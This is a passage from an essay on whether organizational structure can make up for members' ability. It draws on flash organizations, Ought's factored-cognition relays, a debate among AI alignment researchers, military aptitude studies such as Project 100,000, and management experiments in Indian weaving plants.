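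Flash teams struggled with larger projects. Bernstein (2017), one of the researchers, explained that they could improve an interface but not design a product, and could build a quick prototype but not finished software. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that the researchers first tried flash teams on open-ended goals, but the teams "kept failing" because nobody could divide the goals completely in advance.

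They then built a different system, in which a leader hired online workers into roles and teams but anyone could propose a change to the plan. A worker copied the current organization, edited its tasks, roles or hierarchy, and sent the result to the person one level up, who accepted or rejected it. Programmers use the same method to change shared code.

Three leaders from outside the research team each had six weeks and a budget. One wanted an app for ambulance crews to send reports to a hospital, another wanted a card game with a mobile app, and the third wanted a web portal for planning workshops. All three finished, and independent experts judged the quality acceptable. The 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. They also made 566 changes to the plan, about one for every six hours worked. Team leads proposed 68% of the changes, ordinary members 22%, and the leaders 9%.

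The ambulance project shows what the changes were for. The app's programmers found they couldn't continue without server software, so the leader hired three people to write it. User feedback later showed that the design didn't suit the most serious injuries, so the team leads added 15 tasks to fix it. The leader also began to worry about American medical privacy law, but nobody on the labour market knew it. He hired a web security engineer in Egypt, who taught himself the law and then advised the team. When nobody available has the knowledge a project needs, an organization can keep the work going only if it can find someone able to learn an unfamiliar subject at short notice.

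Structure also contributed a great deal. Most of the workers had never met, and they learned from the role descriptions what they were responsible for and whom to ask. Valentine and colleagues also point out that when earlier crowd systems let workers write new steps, those who lacked context about the rest of the plan often made inconsistent or illogical changes.

The project was a demonstration without a control group. The three organizations differed from the failed pilots in their hierarchy, their hiring and their freedom to change the plan, so the project can't show how much each of these helped. Some workers thought the leaders changed things too often and should have planned more carefully at the start. The portal's leader also had to settle for a less ambitious product when time and money ran short.

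In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied 22 workers in six web-development teams that followed fixed workflows, using chat logs, surveys, activity records and finished work. The workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases they also stopped workers from adapting their plans when circumstances changed. The researchers concluded that fixed workflows may never be enough for complex work, because such work always needs some adaptation.

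That conclusion is stronger than six case studies can support. Someone who had built a hundred ambulance apps could have put the server software and the serious injuries into the original plan. The 566 changes suggest that the first plans left out a lot, but some of it was new only to these leaders. The problem is more serious when the missing information doesn't exist until the work is under way, as when one of the portal's programmers had a family emergency and the team needed someone with the same skills. Even then, a rule for replacing absent programmers might be enough.

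### Solving problems in small pieces

An experimenter can also leave people free to decide but restrict what they know. Ought (2018), a non-profit research lab, wanted to know whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing them into small pieces that others could work on without knowing the whole question. It called this factored cognition. It hoped that machine learning systems would eventually do most of the work, but it began with people.

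In seven one-hour sessions, groups of 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person usually had 90 seconds to answer part of a question or divide it further. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so most questions were unfinished when the session ended.

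Ought was confident the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also thought the 90-second limit had made people frantic. A limit on how much text each person could read and write, such as 400 characters, would force them to divide the work without rushing them.

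In Ought's second experiment, programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, and the next one took over with only the puzzle, the code and a shared document of notes. Altogether, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, and they solved four of them in about 47 hours of work.

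Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because the average problem received only about 70 minutes of work, and the organizers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and many players took part only a few times. The organizers concluded that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than the usual way of working, but did not claim to have settled whether hard problems can be divided.

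In one relay, 41 players worked in succession on a problem for almost seven hours and failed. They made considerable progress, but nobody found a line of code that handled the first digit of a number wrongly. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program in ten minutes. One player remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that had no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

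Players also improved the structure as they went. They began to label their notes so that later players could see what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and listing next steps. These habits might have made later relays much more successful, but the experiment ended before anyone could find out. Still, most relays failed even though every player was a programmer with general intelligence. Having a generalist in every role is therefore not enough to make an organization competent, which limits how much of an organization's success the objection can explain by its members' intelligence.

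*What we do and why* (2019) explains that Ought changed its approach because dividing any interesting task produced extremely large trees of subtasks. Ought instead asked people to divide the job of checking an answer, since checking is often easier than finding the answer. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each defended an answer, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each question another judge had to choose between the experts' replies in the same way.

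The trees of subquestions grew too large here as well. One grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments to 22 people over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had expected players to discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their tactics worked only under these rules and for music reviews. Ought decided that a few people would have to work on strategies full time, and said it hadn't yet shown the method to be reliable.

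In a simpler experiment, Ought (2020) gave judges arguments about film reviews. An expert who had read a whole review wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if it accepted every step. The results below are from the settings that worked best.

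| What a judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

In the last row, 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true, which is impressive for judges who never saw the review or even the whole argument. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the results. With two other settings it tried, only 60% of accepted claims were true, not much better than the 49% expected from accepting claims at random. The longer arguments did not do clearly better than the short ones.

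One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only these words could reasonably accept the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had already graduated from college. The evidence for this was scattered through a review perhaps 5,000 characters long, and the opposing expert couldn't fit it into a quotation of about 200 characters. The judge was intelligent enough to see the mistake but never received the information.

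Requiring every step to pass also made it easy to reject true claims. If judges accept a sound step nine times out of ten, independently of the others, an argument with four sound steps passes about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Mistakes by the experts also contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims under one setting. Ought proposed deeper arguments, better checks on the experts and rebuttals in the expert's own words, all of which would change the structure rather than the judges.

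### Can every problem be divided?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the relays to argue against a proposal by fellow researcher Paul Christiano. In the proposal, a person with little time to answer a question passes parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same with their parts. In practice, AI models trained to imitate the person would take the place of the copies. Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would expect this to fail. One participant had told him that the relay players spent most of their turns catching up, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

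Wentworth accepted that assembly lines divide work well, and that competitive markets do too when many suppliers sell interchangeable products, but he denied that people can divide problems in general. A plan to make AI safe by dividing problems would require dividing every part of every problem that came up, and he thought that one indivisible part could be enough to ruin the plan. Most firms face a much less strict standard, since a firm can give an indivisible problem to one very good engineer.

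One critic replied that large groups obviously achieve things that individuals can't, and that nearly all the most valuable start-ups have more than a hundred employees. Wentworth answered that a hundred people working for a month put in a hundred times as many hours as one person. He doubted that they could succeed if each did only a small, simple part and nobody did a large piece of the thinking. Successful companies don't settle this, because most of them have people who understand large pieces of the work.

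The computer scientist Wei Dai questioned the comparison with human institutions. People in a company have different interests, even when most of them mean well, while copies of one agent would want the same thing. Companies also have to limit how many coordinators they employ because people are expensive, but copies could be cheap enough to use as many as needed. Dai pointed out that economists' explanations of why firms exist and why markets fail depend on conflicting interests. If everyone in these theories shared the same goal, most of the inefficiency would disappear.

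Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared the same aims and still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks much of the difficulty comes from a lack of information. It is hard to find out which part of a large project caused a success or failure, even if nobody is trying to claim credit. People can also learn from market prices what things cost others, which would be useful even in a group whose members all wanted the same thing.

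Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked, as long as they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a fixed price for it. Even though they trusted each other to report honestly, the price saved them a great deal of negotiation. Dai accepted the point but thought that conflicting interests add a further problem, because they give people a reason to misstate their costs. He also asked why an organization with shared goals and unlimited free labour would still fail to coordinate.

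Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, added that copies would need to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee. He also expected an organization of astronomically many copies to have strategies that no human bureaucracy could use. Wentworth found the first point persuasive and thought people should test it. The second did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He expected a small team of copies of himself to do fine, but mainly because they wouldn't use many copies.

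The relays support Wentworth on one point. The players were volunteers with no budgets or promotions to fight over, and they still lost a lot of time at handoffs, so conflicting interests can't be the whole explanation. But most of them hardly knew each other. Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) found in a field experiment that online teams whose members already knew each other performed twice as well as teams of strangers. Copies of one agent would share a vocabulary and a way of taking notes, so they might lose much less time at each handoff. But a copy of the previous player would still have had only ten minutes to read ten pages of notes.

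## Filling the same jobs with less able people

Instead of removing discretion from a job, an employer can keep the job as it is and give it to someone who learns more slowly. If the work gets done about as well as before, the job needed less ability than its previous holders had. If the work goes badly wrong, the job requires a minimum level of ability that the new worker lacks.

Most employers hire the best applicants they can get, so they never find out how the others would have done. Armed forces are an exception. They need huge numbers of people in wartime, they give every recruit the same written test, and they train people for hundreds of jobs, from cooking to repairing radios. Twice between 1966 and 1980, the American military took in several hundred thousand recruits with low scores, once on purpose and once by mistake.

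### Project 100,000

In August 1966, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced that the military would start accepting men it had been turning away. He hoped that military training would lift them out of poverty, and he thought the entrance test underestimated men from poor families. The programme was called Project 100,000, after the number of extra men he wanted each year.

Warne (2026), in *Reassessing Project 100,000*, reviewed the scattered research on what happened to the men who joined under the lower standards. Between October 1966 and December 1971, 341,127 men joined this way. About 9% had physical problems that the military thought it could correct, mostly with their weight. The other 91% had low scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a written test of general aptitude.

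The military sorts these scores into categories, from Category I (the top 7% of the population) to Category V (the bottom 9%). Nearly all the low-scoring men in the project came from the lower half of Category IV, between the 10th and 20th percentiles. Their median IQ was 83, compared with an average of 100. About one person in eight scores 83 or less.

The scores probably reflected schooling as well as ability. The typical man had spent more than ten years at school but read at the level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old. Nearly 45% were unemployed when they joined, and 37% were Black, in a country that had only recently begun to desegregate its schools. Warne argues that the low scores still measured real limits, because better teaching in the services did not reveal many hidden high achievers. But the remedial reading courses lasted only weeks or months, so we can't tell from them what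 ten years of better schooling would have done.

Most of the men did what the military asked of them. In the project's early years, 94.6% passed basic training, compared with 97.5% of a comparison group. Among those who passed, about 90% completed the course for their first job, compared with 96% in the comparison group. After 19 to 24 months, two-thirds had reached one of the two ranks considered an achievement in a first tour, compared with 82% of other men. In 1983, 8,262 of them were still serving, and nearly a fifth of these held ranks that involve supervising dozens or even hundreds of people.

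The same figures look worse as failure rates. In basic training, 5.4% of the project's men failed, more than twice the 2.5% in the comparison group. Failure also depended on how badly the military needed men. Between July 1969 and June 1970, when the services were shrinking, 12.4% of the project's men failed basic training, compared with 4.4% of other men. It seems unlikely that the project's men had become so much less able in a year, so pass rates also reflect how willing an organization is to keep struggling recruits.

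Supervisors' ratings add little evidence of how well the men did their jobs. McNamara ordered that commanders not learn which of their men had come in through the project, which should have limited prejudice. But more than 90% of the first Army group received the top efficiency rating, "excellent", and ratings this uniform can't show whether one soldier did the job better than another.

The men also faced risks that no experimenter would be allowed to impose. Nobody knows whether they died at a higher rate than other servicemen. In one sample of Marines on two-year tours, 4.8% of the project's men died, compared with 4.2% of others, a difference that could be due to chance. The project did not end the men's poverty either. In a follow-up in 1986 and 1987, its veterans with full-time jobs earned 28% less per hour than similar men who had never served, although military service may not have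 been the cause.

### Which jobs the men could learn

The pass rates are averages across very different jobs, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968) gives separate figures for nine kinds of work. The table shows which kinds of work the Army assigned to the project's men and to other recruits, and how many of the project's men it dropped from each kind of training.

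| Kind of Army job | Project men sent there | Other recruits sent there | Project men dropped from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and gun crews | 40.5% | 39.7% | 2.4% |
| Service and supply | 19.8% | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Crafts | 4.8% | 3.7% | 8.8% |
| Electrical and mechanical repair | 16.2% | 14.0% | 16.9% |
| Medical and dental | 1.4% | 3.0% | 17.7% |
| Clerical | 10.1% | 13.1% | 17.8% |
| Communications and intelligence | 4.7% | 7.9% | 18.7% |
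| Electronics repair | 2.2% | 4.5% | 25.5% |
| Other technical work | 0.3% | 2.5% | 43.0% |

Overall, the Army dropped 8.8% of the project's men, compared with 4.1% of other men on the same courses. It steered the project's men towards easier work. If it had instead spread them over the nine kinds of job as it did other recruits, and their drop rate in each kind had stayed the same, it would have dropped about 10.8% of them.

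So the choice between broad kinds of job made only a modest difference. But the Army probably steered these men toward easier work more than this suggests, because it had 145 different courses for them and could pick the easier ones within each group. The few it sent to learn electronics were presumably the most promising. The other services did this more. The Marine Corps put 81% of its project men into infantry, gun crews and similar jobs, compared with 49% of other recruits.

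The Navy sent 30 men with IQs between 85 and 90, near the top of the project's range, through a sequence of three courses in repairing airframes, the bodies of aircraft. The final course was mostly practical, and instructors hoped extra help would get the men through the abstract material in the first two. A third of the men had to repeat the first course, and more than 85% had to repeat each of the other two. Six of the 30 (20%) still failed the final course, compared with a usual failure rate of 1.2% for the sequence.

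The usual trainees had an average IQ of about 110. On some tests of job knowledge, the project's men scored more than two standard deviations lower, so a typical one would rank below about 98% of the usual trainees. The gap was smaller in practical work such as shaping metal, and with only 30 men the researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance. After the men had maintained aircraft for seven months, their supervisors rated them about 0.8 standard deviations lower than the others, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance.

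Warne presents the course as an example of the limits that a low IQ puts on people, and the men did need much more teaching. But 24 of the 30 finished a course that the Navy normally gave to people who scored far higher on the test. For an organization with plenty of instructors and time, the job required less ability than the entrance standard implied. The extra teaching may not have been worthwhile, though, since a tour of duty lasted only 18 to 24 months, including training.

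### Whether experience closes the gap

A slow learner might catch up after a few years. Robert Vineberg and Elaine Taylor tested this in *Performance in Four Army Jobs by Men at Different Aptitude Levels* (1972), a study for the Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO). They studied about 1,500 tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks, some new to the job and some with many years in it. Each man carried out real tasks from his job while an observer scored him. He also took a test of job knowledge, and his supervisor rated him.

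In the lowest-scoring group, 33% of newcomers did better on the tasks than the median newcomer, compared with 85% of men with more than 30 months in the job. A manager choosing between an experienced man with a low score and an average beginner should therefore usually have picked the experienced man.

But men with higher scores improved with practice too. Among tank crewmen and cooks, the low scorers took five years or more to catch up on practical tasks. Among repairmen and supply specialists, they never did. The gaps were also larger on more difficult tasks. On the test of job knowledge, the low scorers did not catch up in any of the four jobs.

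Vineberg and Taylor compared different men at different stages of experience. If the least successful low scorers had left the Army early, the experienced ones would look better than they should. In a later analysis, the same researchers found this unlikely to explain the results.

*Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*, a 2005 review by the American research institute RAND, describes a similar result for eight Air Force maintenance jobs. Airmen with higher scores did better on practical tests in every job, and in most cases they still did after three years.

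Practice can teach a cook to prepare the same breakfast for 200 people every morning, whatever his test score. Warne points out that a gap in job knowledge would handicap him mainly when something unusual happens, such as a delivery that doesn't arrive. This fits the idea that general intelligence helps most in learning a job and handling its exceptions. The link to exceptions is a plausible inference, but the knowledge test asked men what they knew and didn't put them in unusual situations. A man can also know what to do without being able to explain it on a test.

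### Small shortfalls in a team

The HumRRO study tested men one at a time, but an organization's results usually depend on several people at once. Winkler, Fernandez and Polich of RAND studied teams of three soldiers in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (1992). Each team set up a battlefield communications network in a simulator, with two soldiers operating terminals and the third operating a relay between them. The researchers assigned soldiers to teams at random and tested 240 teams of soldiers who had just finished training and 84 teams from active-duty units.

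They also asked 187 teams of new graduates to find six faults, chosen because a team could find them fastest by working together. They then used a statistical model to predict how a team's average test score would affect its chances of success, allowing for differences in experience, education and background.

| Team's average score (percentiles in category) | Active-duty team gets the network working | New graduates get the network working | New graduates find at least three of six faults |
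|---|---|---|---|
| Category I (93–99) | 89% | 76% | 66% |
| Category II (65–92) | 80% | 60% | 49% |
| Category IIIA (50–64) | 63% | 40% | 29% |
| Category IIIB (31–49) | 47% | 25% | 17% |
| Category IV (10–30) | 29% | 13% | 9% |

The top and bottom rows are partly guesswork, because few teams had averages that high or low. The middle rows, for categories IIIA and IIIB, are more reliable. Both categories are close to the population average, with midpoints equivalent to IQs of about 103 and 96, yet an active-duty team's chance of success fell from 63% in IIIA to 47% in IIIB.

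The effect was much smaller for individual soldiers. When operators prepared their own equipment, the same fall in test scores lowered their chance of doing a task correctly by 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 15 to 17 points for teams.

The economist Michael Kremer had a model that could explain the difference. He published it in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which took its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Thousands of other parts worked properly, but they could not make up for the seal. In the model, a product needs *n* tasks, and one worker does each. A worker's quality, *q*, is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. If we leave out machinery, the expected output is

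output = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *B* is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, small shortfalls add up to a large one. Ten workers who each preserve 99% of the value together preserve about 90% of it (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Ten workers who each preserve 90% together preserve only about 35%.

In the model, a good worker is also worth more to a firm that already has good workers. Replacing one 90% worker with a 99% worker saves about 8% of the product's full value if the other nine are 99% workers, but only about 3.5% if they are 90% workers. Kremer used this to explain why people of similar skill tend to work together and why small differences in skill can go with large differences in pay.

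Multiplying individual success rates fits the signal teams' results fairly well. Suppose the network works only if all three soldiers do their part, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. A team that succeeds 63% of the time then needs soldiers who each succeed about 86% of the time, since 0.86³ is roughly 0.63. A team that succeeds 47% of the time needs soldiers who each succeed about 78% of the time. A gap of 8 points between individuals therefore produces the gap of 16 points between teams, and 8 points is at the top of the range that Winkler and colleagues measured. For the new graduates, the same calculation requires an individual gap of about 11 points, somewhat above that range.

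This agreement doesn't prove that Kremer's model is right. The individual figures came from other soldiers doing partly different tasks. Formulas that multiplied the members' scores also fitted about as well as formulas that added them. The team's average score predicted success better than its lowest score did, so one weak member did not make a team fail.

Kremer's model also leaves out an important part of structure, which is people checking each other's work. Suppose a worker gets a step right 90% of the time and a checker catches and corrects nine out of ten of the mistakes. The step now goes right 99% of the time, and a chain of ten such steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%. De Prony's table office had two teams do every calculation to catch mistakes. An organization can make up for a good deal of missing ability this way if checking a step takes much less ability than doing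 it. But if checking takes just as much, the people who make the mistakes will also miss many of them. Trainees looking for faults in a communications network were in roughly that position.

A second RAND study tested soldiers who operated the Patriot, a missile system for shooting down aircraft. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, found that moving up one category on the aptitude test helped an operator at least as much as another year of experience. In a simulated battle that mixed several kinds of defence, the predicted results were 65 for Category I operators, 46 for Category IIIA and 30 for Category IV. RAND labels these figures both as probabilities of success and as points out of 100. The figures for battlefield survival fall from 68 to 26.

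The gap is smaller when measured by aircraft shot down. Of 78 hostile aircraft, Category I operators shot down 53 and the lower-scoring Category IV operators shot down 42, about a fifth fewer. Category IV operators also needed 24 missiles for every ten tactically correct kills, compared with 20, and let the enemy hit 14 of the sites they were defending, compared with 10. The radar and computers probably handled much of the task regardless of who operated them. A commander defending a city would care more about the extra hits than about the drop in kills.

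These results look much worse for low scorers than those of Project 100,000, but men in the training courses only had to reach a minimum standard and often got a second attempt, whereas participants in the RAND studies had one attempt at difficult tasks. An organization that only needs each member to be good enough can therefore tolerate a wider range of ability than one that needs several people to get something right together at the first try.

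### Ability and performance in civilian jobs

Soldiers are mostly young and do some unusual work, so the same pattern may not appear elsewhere. Psychologists have compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings in hundreds of civilian workplaces. They usually report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if ability and performance are unrelated and 1 if one predicts the other perfectly.

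For years, the standard figure for the correlation was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They also reported that the correlation rose with job complexity, from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.40 for semi-skilled ones and 0.58 for professional and managerial ones. Similarly, in the Army, few of the project's men failed infantry training, but many failed technical courses.

More recent estimates are lower. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the older evidence and reduced the average to 0.31. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024), Sackett and another group of colleagues used 113 studies, all from this century, and found an average of 0.16 before statistical corrections and 0.22 after them. They suggested that part of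 the decline may come from changes in the kinds of jobs people do, since manufacturing dominated the older studies.

Much of the dispute is about the corrections. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25 between test scores and supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise hides part of any real relationship. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, researchers correct for the noise by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.25 / √0.6 ≈ 0.32.

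They may also correct for restricted range. If an employer hired only people with high scores, its employees will differ less in ability than the applicants did, which makes ability look less important than it is. If the employees' scores are only two-thirds as spread out as the applicants', the usual formula raises a correlation of 0.32 to about 0.46.

Sackett and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had applied a large correction of this kind to studies that didn't need it. In most of the studies, employers had tested existing employees whom they had hired without using the test, so the scores should have been nearly as spread out as among applicants. In a 2023 reply, In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth argued that employers also narrow the range of scores in other ways, such as through interviews and educational requirements. The size of the right correction depends on how much these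 methods narrow the range, which few of the old studies recorded.

The choice of correlation makes a practical difference. A worker with an IQ of about 85 is one standard deviation below average in ability. If ability and performance both follow bell curves, this worker's chance of outperforming the average worker is about 28% with a correlation of 0.51, 37% with 0.31, and 41% with 0.22. Vineberg and Taylor's 33% for low-scoring newcomers lies within this range, although it is based on scored tasks rather than ratings.

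All of these figures describe differences between people who already have the training and the job, so they can't measure how much an ability that all of them share contributes. A correlation of 0.22 therefore doesn't mean that general intelligence contributes little to the results.

### What changed around the men

A substitution test should change only the person, but Project 100,000 changed the work too. Trainers spent less time on lectures and more on practice, and they rewrote manuals so that men who read poorly could follow them. The new manuals also helped men with higher test scores. The project is decent evidence that better structure can lower the minimum ability a job requires, but it can't show how the same men would have done with the old manuals.

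The project's men also worked among people with higher scores. In the project's first full year, the average IQ of new Army recruits fell by only one point, from 101.3 to 100.3. A supply clerk who couldn't understand a form could usually ask the man at the next desk. By taking the simpler jobs, the project's men also freed others for harder ones, so the Army may have gained even when a man did his job slightly worse than his predecessor. Warne concludes that the change in average ability was too small to affect how the military functioned as a whole. The project is therefore much better evidence of how less able individuals do their jobs than of how an organization made up of them would perform.

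The scoring error of 1976 to 1980 came closer to testing the organization. The services had begun to use a new entrance test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery. The table used to convert the number of right answers into a percentile gave people with low scores percentiles that were too high. As a result, the services admitted 423,590 people from Categories IV and V by mistake, more than during the whole of Project 100,000. Officials discovered the error in 1980.

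Recruiters could not set these people apart, because they didn't know whose scores were really low. Warne reports that this time performance got noticeably worse, although he thinks the training methods developed for Project 100,000 may have limited the damage. But the draft had also ended in 1973, and at the end of 1976 Congress closed a generous veterans' education scheme to new recruits, which probably put off some of the people the services most wanted. The error is therefore fairly good evidence that a large fall in ability harms an organization that isn't structured to handle it, but poor evidence of how much harm it does.

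The more serious limit of this test, for the objection to Drexler, is that no version of it removed general intelligence. A man with an IQ of 83 could follow a joke, find his way around an unfamiliar town and notice that a friend was in trouble. He could learn to cook, then to drive a truck, then to lay telephone wire, even if each took him longer than others. Many of the project's men learned a second job after failing the course for the first.

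The studies measure how much results fall as ability declines within the human range. Results fell slightly in infantry training and steeply in technical courses and signal teams. These findings can't be extended to a device that can only match invoices, because the device is not equivalent to a person with a very low score. It would fail every question on the aptitude test but might still match invoices faster than anyone in Category I. Neither the small declines nor the large ones therefore show whether an organization needs generalists.

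The aptitude test also measures how easily people learn, not how many different jobs they can already do. One study in RAND's review estimated how many people an air base would need to maintain 72 aircraft, depending on how many jobs each person could do. With ten separate specialties, the base would need 100 people, who would be busy 60% of the time and have an average of 50 days' training. If everyone could do every job, it would need only 69 people, who would be busy 87% of the time, but each would need 900 days' training.

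Specialists in narrow jobs could cover all the work, but they often had to wait for the right kind of fault. Mainly for that reason, the base needed almost a third fewer people when its staff were versatile. Even so, the specialists were narrow only in their training. Any of them could have held a torch while a colleague worked, or noticed a fuel leak that was somebody else's job to fix.

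## Keeping the people and changing the organization

If an organization's results depended only on its members' ability, reorganizing the same people would make little difference. Researchers have tested this by giving the same workforce new procedures and by following people who work in more than one organization.

### Better management in Indian weaving plants

Well-managed firms tend to be more productive, but this may be because successful firms can more easily afford good management. To separate the two explanations, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues paid consultants to improve the management of randomly chosen factories (Bloom, Eifert et al., 2011, *Does Management Matter*).

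All the plants wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. The researchers offered free consulting to 66 firms, and 17 accepted. These were family firms with about 270 employees on average. The researchers picked 6 plants at random as controls and 14 plants in the other firms for the full treatment. In every plant, consultants spent a month measuring performance and recommending changes. In the treatment plants, they stayed another four months to help managers carry out the recommendations.

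They recommended 38 practices, all standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Plants were to service their looms regularly, keep the floor clear, label their yarn and count it daily, write job descriptions and reward good work. Before the experiment, 93% of the treatment plants wrote down defects in the cloth, but none had a standard way of analysing them and acting on the results. A faulty loom could spoil cloth for weeks while menders repaired the damage. Under the new system, defects showed up in a daily score, and managers dealt with the loom at the next day's meeting.

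The treatment plants went from using 26% of the practices to using 63%. In the 2011 analysis, their defects fell by about a third and their yarn stocks by 16%. The published version, *Does Management Matter* (2013), reports that productivity rose 17% in the first year. Productivity here means output relative to all the labour, machinery and materials used.

The firms did not hire staff or buy machines because of the project, so their people were about as intelligent as before. The treatment plants had clever consultants for several months, but the gains continued long after the consultants stopped helping.

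Twenty plants is a small sample, so the researchers checked whether luck could explain the fall in defects. They recalculated the effect for each of the 12,376 ways to choose which 11 of the 17 firms received the help, and fewer than 2% gave a difference as large as the real one. The consulting firm also collected the data, so it could have made its own work look better than it was, although the researchers visited every other month to go through the figures with the owners.

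Managers gained discretion under the new procedures. Owners had kept most decisions to themselves, partly because they feared that managers would cheat them. Daily figures for stocks, quality and output made theft harder to hide. A typical owner then cut his visits from every day to three days a week, and let the plant manager hire weavers, award small bonuses and plan maintenance. Structure and judgement seem to have worked together here, which is some evidence that they interact.

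The researchers returned to the plants in 2017. *Do Management Interventions Last* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports how many of the 38 practices the plants were using.

| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40% of their gain, less than the research team had predicted. Judging by the averages, their lead over the control plants seems to have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 14, but the researchers estimate that it was about 20 points in both years after adjusting for where each plant started. Owners had also copied the practices to their other plants, which by 2017 used about as many as the treatment plants did.

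The researchers could not afford to measure output again, so they counted looms and employees. The treatment firms had raised looms per employee by about 51% relative to the control firms. The researchers inferred from the usual relation between looms and output in the local industry that each worker produced about 35% more. The effect is large after so many years, but the estimate is based on an indirect measure at 17 firms.

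The arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the cases in which a treatment plant dropped a practice. The practices lost this way had never fully become part of the plants' structure, because they depended on one person who believed in them. Plants never dropped 14 of the 38 practices once they had adopted them. These included recording defects by type, disposing of old stock and preventive maintenance. Plants were more likely to give up wall displays and daily meetings about defects. So procedures that needed a manager's attention every day often lapsed, though daily meetings with the production team survived.

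### The same person in two organizations

A heart surgeon who operates at two hospitals in the same month is equally intelligent in both. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used this fact to study how much of a surgeon's success carries over from one hospital to another. They looked at coronary bypass operations, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to route blood around a blocked artery. Most of the surgeons were contractors who could work at several hospitals, whereas the nurses and technicians usually worked at only one.

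An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. In a typical quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. The researchers adjusted for how ill each patient was and for the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital.

Surgeons did better at a hospital where they had recently operated a lot. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's cases at a hospital was associated with a 0.34 percentage point drop in the risk of death there, from a typical risk of 1.8%. The same increase in cases at other hospitals was associated with a drop of only 0.01 points, which could easily be chance. If practice had improved only the surgeon's manual skill and general judgement, practice at other hospitals should have helped too.

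Huckman and Pisano suggest two explanations. Surgeons may get to know a hospital's staff and equipment, and an experienced team can work with few words. Alternatively, a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best nurses and anaesthetists. When the researchers accounted for influence, using each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure, familiarity still seemed to matter, but the difference between cases at the same hospital and cases elsewhere was no longer statistically clear. Good results could also lead to more operations, since doctors may refer more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon already does well.

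Even taken at face value, the effect is moderate. The researchers calculated that if every surgeon who worked at several hospitals had moved all their cases to their main one, about 12 fewer patients would have died per year, out of 598. The surgeon's record also predicted the next patient's chances of survival, and adding the hospital's record did not detectably improve the prediction. The two records were correlated, so this doesn't prove that hospitals were unimportant. But much of what the study found was specific to the combination of surgeon and hospital, and a surgeon has to learn how a hospital works before working well there.

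Stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, seem even easier to move. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 leading analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst who changed banks usually stayed in New York, covered the same industry and served the same clients. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

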